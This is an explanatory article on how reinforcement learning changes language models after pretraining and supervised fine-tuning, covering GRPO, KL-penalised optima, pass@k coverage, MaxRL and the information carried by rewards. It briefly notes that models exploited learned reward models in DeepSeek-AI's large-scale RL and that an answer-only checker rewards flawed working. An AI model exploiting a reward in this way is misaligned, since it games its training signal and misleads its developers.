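# What reinforcement learning can and cannot add to a language model after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

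## What do pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each do?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers usually train such a model in three stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict very large amounts of existing text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to reproduce example responses that somebody has chosen. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

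Researchers disagree about how much the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), contributes. One view is that RL can generalise, so a model rewarded on many examples can learn a principle that also works on cases outside its training. According to this view, a small amount of RL does much less, and mostly makes the model favour outputs it could already produce. How much RL counts as small is itself contested. Both claims compare a model before and after RL, so they are hard to judge without knowing what each stage does to the probabilities of the model's outputs.

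### One prompt through three stages

Take the prompt "A school orders 17 boxes of pencils with 24 pencils in each. How many pencils is that?" The answer is 408.

During pretraining the model meets passages of text, each a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to lower the next-token loss:

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

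Suppose a worksheet in the training text contains "17 × 24 = 408". If the model gives "408" a probability of 0.2, the token adds about 1.6 to the loss; at a probability of 0.5, it adds about 0.7. Grammar, facts and arithmetic all help the model predict text, so training stores all of them in the parameters to some degree. Pretraining produces a base model, which is not yet an assistant. Given the pencil question, it assigns some probability to a correct answer, some to a wrong answer and, because worksheets often list similar questions together, some to a second question about crayons.

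Many developers now add mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that keeps the same loss but uses data resembling the tasks RL will later reward, such as worked solutions to maths problems. Mid-training makes a worked solution to the pencil prompt more likely even before RL starts.

SFT needs a demonstration, for instance "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so there are 408 pencils." With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the demonstrated response, the loss is

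$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{demo}}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The log probability of a whole response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so this is the pretraining loss applied to chosen responses. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, stress that the formula specifies what to do with the demonstrations but not where they come from. They may be written by a person or by a stronger model, in which case the procedure is distillation. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used distillation to pass the reasoning behaviour of a large model on to several small ones.

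In RL nobody supplies a response. Training begins from a starting model, which may be a base model or one that has already had SFT, and the model samples complete outputs, known as rollouts. Each rollout gets a reward $R(x,y)$. The usual objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

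where $D$ is the set of training prompts. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over outputs has moved from that of a reference model, normally the starting model. It is zero when the two agree, it grows as the trained model comes to favour outputs that the reference model rarely gives, and $\beta$ sets its price.

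That penalty can be weak or left out. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as optional. DeepSeek-AI kept it but set $\beta$ to 0.001, and every 400 steps replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. After the first 400 steps of that run, the penalty no longer tied the model to its starting point.

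The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its output serves as $R$. This suits qualities like helpfulness, which people recognise easily but cannot write down as a rule. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems much like the one about pencils, the checker extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the known answer. A match earns 10 and anything else earns 0. The checker doesn't examine the working, so a response that reaches 408 through two errors that cancel out also earns 10.

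Developers do not always run the stages in this order. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL directly on a base model, without SFT, because it hypothesized that human examples of reasoning might limit what the model explores. The model's prose was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek-AI trained the successor, DeepSeek-R1, with SFT on a few thousand examples, then RL, then a second round of SFT, then more RL. It used rule-based rewards for maths and code, and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. It did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale RL.

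### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek-AI trained both models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many open experiments also use. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it adjusts a model's parameters directly according to how well the model's own samples score. One step on the pencil prompt goes like this.

1. The model samples a group of rollouts, say eight. Two of them end in 408 and six end in some other number.
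2. The checker gives the two correct rollouts a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, 0.25, from each. The correct rollouts now stand at +0.75 and the wrong ones at −0.25. DeepSeek-AI's version also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58. These numbers are the advantages.
4. An update to the parameters raises the probability of every token in the rollouts with positive advantage and lowers it for every token in the others, in proportion to the advantage.

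For a group of $G$ rollouts $o_1, \dots, o_G$ to a question $q$, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage and the basic direction of the update are

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}, \qquad \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

The full objective adds the KL penalty and a clipping rule, which removes the incentive to push a rollout's probability further once it has changed by more than a set factor since sampling. Without those additions, the update looks a lot like SFT. Both use the gradient of $\log p_\theta$, but in RL the model writes the text itself, and a weight, which may be negative, multiplies each example's gradient.

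GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so if a correct solution includes a pointless detour, the detour is reinforced too. Training distinguishes useful steps from useless ones only over many samples. If all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the step apart from the KL penalty. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than older methods because it depends on comparisons within a group. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, 512 in all, at every training step.

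The update also affects the model's responses to other prompts, because the same parameters produce all of its outputs. A change that makes "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68" more likely here will probably also affect how the model answers a question about 13 boxes of 26. The generalising half of the claim depends on this effect. Only experiments can show whether what carries over is a method for multiplying or a habit of phrasing.

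### Text the model would never write

The pencil sum has a neater solution. The numbers 17 and 24 are each 3.5 away from 20.5, so their product is 20.5² − 3.5², or 420.25 − 12.25, which is 408. Suppose the starting model would write this solution once in a billion attempts. A teacher can put it in the SFT data, and the loss then produces large gradients on its tokens because the model assigns them such low probability. On-policy RL, which trains on the current model's own samples, cannot reinforce the solution until the model produces it. At eight rollouts per step and unchanged odds, that would take roughly 125 million steps.

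*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) also distinguishes pretraining and SFT, which approximate a fixed, external dataset, from RL, which learns from the model's own generations. Most of the later argument about what RL can add is based on this difference.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested what SFT and RL each contribute in a deliberately simple experiment. The task was to produce one exact string, a famous film line about life and a box of chocolates. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, did not produce it once in 10,000 samples. After RL with a sparse reward, given only for complete success, the rate was still 0%. SFT on a mixture in which the line made up a fifth of the examples raised the rate to 42.8%, and the same RL then raised it to 100%. Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.5%, reached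 99.9% with RL alone.

This toy experiment used RL to try to make models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters recite a single film quotation. The task doesn't require RL, but its simplicity makes the mechanism easy to see. Under a sparse reward, the outcome depended on whether the model ever sampled the quotation.

The difference between SFT and RL is not always this clear, for two reasons. First, a developer can sample from a model, keep the correct responses and run SFT on those, which limits SFT to the same material as RL. Li and Liu therefore argue that experiments meant to isolate RL's contribution should compare it with SFT on reward-selected samples, not with SFT on whatever demonstrations were available. Second, the pool of likely samples changes during RL. After a thousand steps, a model may readily write things that the starting model almost never wrote, particularly if a dense reward,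 which gives credit for partial progress, has led it there gradually.

### Three meanings of "adding"

When people ask whether RL adds anything to a model, they may have any of three things in mind.

The weakest of these is reweighting, where the model more often produces an output it could already produce. For example, the correct answer to the pencil problem goes from two rollouts in eight to seven in eight.

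A stronger meaning is coverage, the set of problems a model can solve within a stated number of attempts. In this sense, RL adds something if the trained model solves a problem in $k$ attempts that the starting model failed to solve in $k$ attempts. Researchers measure coverage with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ samples. The limit on attempts is necessary because a language model gives practically every string of tokens a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts any model would solve everything and no training could add coverage. Li and Liu include such a limit in their concept of accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce on a finite budget. They call reweighting within that set "capability elicitation" and reserve "capability creation" for changes to the set itself.

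The third meaning is that training builds a new mechanism, a computation that was not in the network before, such as a procedure for carrying digits in long multiplication. Counting correct answers cannot show that this has happened. A new mechanism might only make the model more reliable at producing answers it could already reach, and coverage might widen only because the model starts to use two old mechanisms in the right order.

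A second experiment by Clay and colleagues shows how much these meanings can differ. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on one competition problem, which asks for the number of pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. With a dense reward for intermediate steps, the share of correct answers rose from 3.92% to 92.2%. But the model had already answered about five of the 128 evaluation samples correctly before this training, and at that success rate it had a better than 99% chance of at least one correct answer in 128 tries. RL therefore added a good deal at $k = 1$ but next to nothing at $k = 128$.

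Clay and colleagues still count the result as new behaviour because the trained model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the reference solution. The reasoning path may well be new, though the evidence comes from the text of the solutions, not from examining the network. The film line is nearly the opposite case. SFT raised its frequency from zero in 10,000 samples to almost half, which is new coverage on any ordinary sampling budget. Yet it seems unlikely that the network needed a new mechanism to combine a dozen common English words that its pretraining data had probably contained many times.

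Headline scores are rarely enough to tell which meaning applies. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model than those in most open experiments, went from 15.6% to 77.9% first-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition during RL. DeepSeek-AI presents the run as evidence that RL develops advanced reasoning strategies. Yue and colleagues sampled repeatedly from other models, mostly of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and concluded that such reasoning paths already exist in the base model. A rise in first-attempt accuracy is consistent with both accounts. In these terms, the reweighting part of the claim is that a short run of RL increases frequency a lot but adds little coverage or mechanism.

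### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that late training mostly selects from what a model can already do is older than RLVR, and its best-known early version was about SFT. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

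If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, most of them from question-and-answer sites, with no RL. Crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned model's responses to 300 test prompts with those of other systems. They judged its response equal or better in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 58% against Google's Bard and in 43% against GPT-4. Adding 30 example dialogues markedly improved its conversation over several turns.

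The result is striking, but it is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it first appears. People's preference between two responses to everyday requests depends a good deal on presentation, which the hypothesis says SFT can teach. The percentages also include ties. And DaVinci003 was built on a different base model, so its loss in the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) also objects that the hypothesis does not precisely define "knowledge" or "capabilities", and that its supporters rely on three seemingly unrelated findings: that a model can be adapted with only a few examples, with changes to only a few parameters, or with a good prompt. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) complains that such studies show only that superficial methods can achieve alignment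 to a certain degree, and leave open how much of ordinary alignment is superficial.

The hypothesis also doesn't carry over to RL without further argument. RL should be more superficial than SFT in one respect, because on-policy RL can't bring in outside text as SFT can. But RL can also involve much more training. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, or more than five million scored attempts.

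## Why would a short run of RL mostly reweight existing behaviour?

The usual RL objective is average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. Its exact solution is the reference model's distribution with the probability of each output multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. If training reached that solution, RL would only reweight existing outputs. Real runs stop before reaching it, and many use a very small β, so the solution explains only part of what they do. Sampling explains much of the rest, because a model learns slowly from a success it rarely produces.

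### The optimum under a KL penalty

Fix one prompt. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the reference model's probability of output $y$ and $\pi(y)$ the new probability. The problem is to choose the probabilities $\pi(y)$, which must add up to one, so as to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. Add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to each $\pi(y)$ and set the result to zero:

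$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda = 0$$

Only $R(y)$ and the two probabilities vary from one output to another, so solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, two of them right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.2, the factor for a right answer is $e^5$, or about 148.

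| Answer | Before RL | Times exp(R/β) | After dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 90% | 0.900 | 5.7% |
| Right, common | 9.9% | 14.693 | 93.3% |
| Right, rare | 0.1% | 0.148 | 0.9% |

After RL, the model answers correctly 94% of the time instead of 10%. The common right answer is still 99 times as likely as the rare one, because both earn the same reward and RL therefore multiplies their probabilities by the same factor.

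Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove this for any pass-or-fail reward in *The Invisible Leash?*. The optimum multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor (9.4 in the example), which does not change their relative frequencies. They also prove that the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts cannot fall, for any $k$. If a real run loses coverage, the training must have departed from this optimum.

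Reweighting can still change which answers a model reaches in practice. The rare right answer turned up about once in 1,000 samples before RL and about once in 106 after it. Someone who draws 200 samples would probably have missed it before RL but would probably see it now.

The KL penalty also limits how much the odds of a right answer against a wrong one can grow, to a factor of at most exp(1/β). At β = 0.2, a solution that the starting model writes once in a billion attempts would rise to about once in 6.7 million, if no other answer were right. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero used β = 0.001, which raises the maximum factor to $e^{1000}$. At that setting, the optimal policy puts nearly all of its probability on right answers, almost regardless of how rare they were in the starting model. The KL penalty therefore explains reweighting well in runs where β is sizeable, but poorly in many of the best-known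 reasoning runs.

GRPO's normalised advantages change the size of the factors but not this pattern. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), each idealised iteration of GRPO with a KL penalty has a solution of the same exponential form. The weights in the exponent depend on the model's success rate at the previous iteration, but all correct outputs still have the same weight.

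### When the common answer pulls ahead

Without a strong penalty, the ratio of 99 to 1 need not hold. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a softmax policy, which turns raw scores into probabilities, as it follows the exact gradient of average reward. For two outcomes $i$ and $j$ they derive

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_iA_i - p_jA_j$$

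where $A_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the current average reward. Two right answers have the same $A$, so the more common of them gains on the other.

We can apply this to the three answers above, stopping when the common right answer is about 16 times as likely as the wrong one, as in the table. By then the common right answer is about 1,200 times as likely as the rare right one. The rare answer earned full reward every time it appeared, but its probability has fallen from 0.1% to about 0.08%.

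Sinha and colleagues conclude that this objective inevitably leads to collapse onto a few outcomes. When they trained a policy with GRPO on a small grid with four equally rewarded regions, it put most of its probability on one of them. Their conclusion applies to the long run, and a short run may keep some of the variety it started with. As wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantage of every right answer approaches zero, so the drift slows. In both versions of the mathematics, nothing helps the rarer of two equally good answers catch up.

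### Why rare successes take so long to learn

A model with only two possible outputs, one right and one wrong, is enough to show how the speed of learning depends on the starting point. Let $p$ be the probability of the right output and $z$ the log of its odds, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training adjusts $z$. The reward is 1 for the right output and 0 for the wrong one, which makes the average reward simply $p$. Gradient ascent then moves $z$ at the rate

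$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

and the probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{dp}{dz}\cdot\frac{dz}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

A small $p$ slows learning twice over. The model rarely samples the right output, so the average update is small, and when $p$ is near zero a given change in $z$ barely moves it. Integrating from a starting probability $p_0$ up to one half gives the time required:

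$$T(p_0) = \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

That comes to about 13 time units from 10%, 108 from 1% and 1,013 from 0.1%. The length of a unit depends on the learning rate, but at any given rate a behaviour ten times as rare takes roughly ten times as long. In a run that starts at 0.1%, the climb to 1% takes about 905 of the 1,013 units, so the reward curve would look almost flat for nine-tenths of the run. The last stretch, from 10% to 50%, takes only 13 units.

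This calculation uses the exact gradient, which in effect averages over unlimited samples, but a real training step uses only a handful. If a model succeeds 3.5% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success with probability $1-0.965^{16}$, or about 43%. That probability falls to 8% at a success rate of 0.5%, and to 1.6% at 0.1%. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a group with no successes gives GRPO no signal about the task.

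### Changing the weight on rare successes

REINFORCE, the ordinary policy gradient, maximises $p$. Other choices of advantage change the objective, and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular algorithms maximise an increasing function of $p$. GRPO maximises approximately $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers, maximises something close to $\log p$.

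These functions are steeper near zero, so they speed up the early part of the climb. In the two-output model, GRPO's objective gives $dp/dt = (p(1-p))^{3/2}$ and the logarithm gives $dp/dt = p(1-p)^2$. The times to reach 50% are then:

| Starting probability | Maximising $p$ | GRPO's objective | Maximising $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 108 | 20 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63 | 7.9 |

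The columns have different natural step sizes, so only the growth down each column is meaningful. With GRPO's objective, a tenfold drop in starting probability roughly triples the wait. With the logarithmic objective, the same drop adds only two or three units to the wait.

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, turn the logarithm into a training method, MaxRL. They start from the identity

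$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

in which $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail. The gradient of $\log p$ is therefore a sum of pass@k gradients, each divided by $k$, and ordinary RL keeps only the first term. MaxRL keeps as many terms as there are rollouts. In practice this takes one changed line of code, which divides each advantage by the group's mean reward. In a group of eight pencil rollouts with two successes, the successes get an advantage of +3 and the failures −1, where GRPO gives about +1.73 and −0.58.

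Tajwar and colleagues compared the objectives by training a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, where they could also maximise the likelihood directly. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from its low starting accuracy, even with 1,024 samples per image. MaxRL came closer to the direct method as the number of samples grew, and nearly matched it at the largest sample counts. On mathematical reasoning, they report that models trained with MaxRL use test-time samples up to 20 times as efficiently as models trained with GRPO.

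So some of the slowness in the two-output model comes from the choice of objective, and a developer can remove it. But the gains in the table assume the exact gradient. With 16 rollouts and a success rate of 0.1%, the true gradient of $\log p$ is 1,000 times as large as that of $p$, but the average MaxRL update is only about 16 times as large, because the sum stops at 16 terms. If all 16 rollouts fail, MaxRL makes no update for that prompt either. Davis and Recht argue that no refinement of the policy gradient can help if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. They also see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain $p$, since a flexible enough model ends up with all its probability on correct answers under any of them. But how quickly the model gets there matters a great deal in a short run.

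### The coverage principle

If RL depends on successes that the model already produces now and then, a good starting model for RL is one that gives every useful response a reasonable chance. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this idea precise. They define a coverage profile, which compares a model $\hat\pi$ with a distribution $\pi$ of good responses:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

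It is the share of good responses that the model gives at most $1/N$ as often as $\pi$ does, so a lower value is better. (This is a property of individual responses, unlike coverage in the sense of the set of problems a model can solve.)

A hypothetical teacher solves the pencil sum 70% of the time by splitting 24 into 20 and 4, and 30% of the time by using the difference of two squares. A model writes the first solution 35% of the time and the second once in a billion attempts. The teacher is therefore twice as likely as the model to write the first solution and 300 million times as likely to write the second. At $N = 16$, only the second ratio is above the threshold, so only that solution counts as uncovered, and the profile is 0.3, the teacher's probability of writing it.

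Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Their coverage principle is that learning to predict the next token in pretraining tends to produce good coverage of whatever the training data covers. They also prove that coverage can improve faster than the prediction loss, without getting worse as responses grow longer. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes deteriorated during training while the KL divergence from the data kept falling. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore pick a worse starting point for RL.

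The proof applies to best-of-N, which never changes the model. Chen and colleagues say the minimal conditions for RL are not known. They also note that some tasks don't require matching whole solutions. In the pencil example, both solutions reach 408, so a model that never writes the second one can still earn full reward.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) comes closer to a theorem about RL itself. It proves a lower bound on the number of times an algorithm must sample from the model. The bound grows as the base model's coverage of the ideal trained model gets worse, up to a limit set by β. The proof uses a hard case in which the base model gives the one good response a very low probability. An algorithm can either keep sampling until that response appears or search through the possible parameter settings, and the amount of searching needed grows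 exponentially with the number of parameters. The bound is a worst-case result for algorithms within the paper's framework, so it does not show that ordinary language tasks are this hard.

### Raising and suppressing a behaviour before RL

Clay and colleagues tested the dependence on starting probability by changing that probability before RL. They used SFT to make one copy of each model more likely to produce the target, and ran the SFT loss in reverse to make another copy less likely to produce it. They then ran the same RL on both copies and on the original model. The targets were the film quotation and the competition problem about pairs of integers, whose answer is 117.

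| Model and target | Untouched: before → after sparse reward | Raised by SFT: before → after sparse reward | Untouched: after dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% | 7.0% |
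| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, problem | 3.92% → 10.2% | 26.6% → 85.9% | 92.2% |

In every row, the suppressed copy started and ended at 0% under both kinds of reward. Every copy whose starting rate SFT had raised learned the target under sparse reward, even the one that started at only 8%. On the quotation task, the untouched models ranked in the same order by final success rate as by starting rate. The results from the suppressed and raised copies are stronger evidence than a correlation across different models, because Clay and colleagues set those copies' starting probabilities themselves.

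The course of training also fits the two-output model. Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then improved quickly. By the same arithmetic, a model starting at Qwen3-1.7B's 0.48% would need to train about six times as long as one starting at 3.52%, or about three times as long with normalised advantages. Clay and colleagues write that Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely under sparse reward, but its success rate rose about twentyfold, and the run may have been too short.

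Starting probability can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began at almost the same rate, 3.52% and 3.92%, but under sparse reward Qwen2-7B came to produce its target nearly always, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stalled at about 10%. This is probably partly because the quotation is always the same dozen or so words, so each success reinforces the same tokens. Correct solutions to the maths problem can differ a lot, and each success also reinforces a good deal of text that didn't contribute to the answer. The two-output model omits this difference because it treats "the right answer" as a single output.

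A behaviour that never appears in a sample may still have a small positive rate. Wu and colleagues give the standard bound: after $n$ failures and no successes, the success rate is below $1-0.05^{1/n}$ with 95% confidence. Qwen3-8B produced no quotation in 10,000 samples, which puts its rate below about 0.03%. The suppressed copy in the maths experiment had only 128 samples, so its starting rate could have been as high as 2.3%. It learned nothing, which suggests that the rate was much lower, but the 128 samples alone don't establish that.

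### How far a dense reward helps

A dense reward ranks failures instead of scoring them all the same, as a sparse reward does, so a model can learn from it before it has ever succeeded. Suppose a solution needs three independent steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 0.1% of the time. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the exact-gradient calculation gives about 460 time units of training to get each step right half the time. If the reward scores each step separately, the model learns each one as a separate problem with a 10% success rate, and the same improvement takes 13 time units.

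For the maths problem, Clay and colleagues built a reward of roughly this kind. A language model with 32 billion parameters checked each solution for five milestones, such as setting up the factorisation and subtracting the double-counted pair (0, 0). Later milestones earned more, to encourage complete solutions. All five together earned 0.6, and the correct answer earned 1. With this reward, the model that went straight into RL ended slightly above the copy that had first been trained on correct solutions.

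For the quotation, the dense reward measured edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the target. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under sparse reward, but Qwen2-1.5B reached only 7%. Qwen3-8B stayed at zero, even though almost any output could now earn some credit. An output can improve its edit distance by having the right length and a few letters in the right places, without the model becoming any more likely to produce the quotation.

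In Clay and colleagues' experiments, dense reward worked well from starting rates of 0.48% and 3.92%, but never from a measured zero. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with vanishing support in the base model. Of the models that started at a measured zero, the suppressed maths model came closest to succeeding. Its average reward climbed to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer. A response earns 0.6 if it reaches all five milestones without the right answer, or if it answers 118, which results from counting (0, 0) twice. The model seems to have learned either most of the derivation or that particular wrong answer.

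The dense reward also contained a lot of outside help, because Clay and colleagues wrote the answer, the milestones and the most tempting mistake into the score. This makes the reward somewhat like a demonstration, and each rollout carries more information than a pass or a fail would. Developers can rarely write such a reward for thousands of problems they haven't solved themselves.

### Which limits belong to RL itself

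Most of the obstacles in these derivations and experiments come from particular training choices. A large β limits how far the probability of a right answer can rise, but a developer can lower β or replace the reference model during training. The wait is ten times longer for a behaviour ten times rarer when training maximises $p$ with a pass-or-fail reward, and a different objective or partial credit shortens it. More rollouts per prompt make it less likely that a group contains no success. If the behaviour is too rare for these changes to help, a small amount of SFT can make it more common first, as it did for Qwen3-8B.

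Two limits remain under all of these changes. First, on-policy RL can only score outputs that the model produces, so a chain of outputs, each likely enough to be sampled, has to lead from the model's current behaviour to the behaviour the developer wants. Second, the objective distinguishes outputs only by their reward, so it doesn't favour a novel solution over a familiar one that scores the same. A developer who wants novel solutions has to reward novelty explicitly.

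Because of these two limits, the number of steps needed to change a behaviour depends on how often the model already produces it. A few hundred steps may be plenty for something the model does 10% of the time, but far too few for something it does once in a million attempts. A short run will therefore mostly change behaviour that was already fairly common, though neither limit permanently confines the model to what it could do at the start.

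All of this mathematics treats each prompt separately, but training a neural network on one prompt can change its behaviour on others. Training on easy multiplications could raise the chance of solving a hard one even if the network never sampled a correct answer to it, and the two-output model cannot represent such a gain.

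## How much information does RL supply?

MaxRL and similar objectives change how strongly a model responds to each success, but no objective can take more information from a reward than the reward contains. A pass-or-fail reward contains very little. A model can learn something from every token it reads in pretraining, whereas in RLVR it may write 100,000 tokens and then receive a single pass-or-fail reward. Some writers conclude that RL cannot be the source of most of what a language model knows or can do.

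### One verdict per rollout

Information theory measures news by how surprising it is. News that had probability $q$ carries $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. If a rollout succeeds with probability $p$, the verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

bits, a quantity known as the binary entropy. At a 50% success rate it is exactly 1 bit. At 1%, a success would carry 6.6 bits, but 99 rollouts in 100 fail, and each failure carries only 0.014 bits because the model was almost certain to fail anyway. The average is 0.08 bits. For rollouts of 100,000 tokens, this gives:

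| Success rate | Bits per rollout, at most | Tokens written per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 213,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 1.2 million |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 8.8 million |

The philosopher Toby Ord compares this with pretraining in his essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that text provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of pretraining. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about 16 bits, but the figure is lower because context makes most tokens fairly predictable. On that estimate, 100,000 tokens of text provide 300,000 bits, while a rollout of the same length provides at most one bit.

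Ord's examples range from maths problems that take more than 10,000 tokens to long software tasks that he guesses take a million. He concludes that the move from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The range is rough because AI companies rarely publish the length of their rollouts.

The figure of 3 bits per token is also uncertain. Ord checks it against his estimate that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters and was trained on ten trillion tokens of text. If each parameter held about 30 bits, the model could store 3 bits per token. But John Schulman, in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), cites earlier work which found that networks store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept only 0.2 bits per token, and the 100,000 tokens of text would leave 20,000 bits in the model instead of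 300,000, which is still far more than one bit.

Ord stresses that all these figures are upper limits. A model may learn less than its training signal contains, and a higher limit for one method doesn't guarantee that the model learns more from it. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is also nearly always more useful than much of the text on the internet, which has very little value. Partial credit could raise the limit for RL, since a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

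### Why the starting success rate matters

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *bits per sample*, focuses on the success rate. In his example, a model has to complete "The sky is" and gives "blue" a probability of one in 100,000. Supervised training shows the model the right word immediately, which provides 16.6 bits. With RL, the model guesses a word, learns that it was wrong and guesses again. By the formula above, each guess provides about 0.0002 bits on average.

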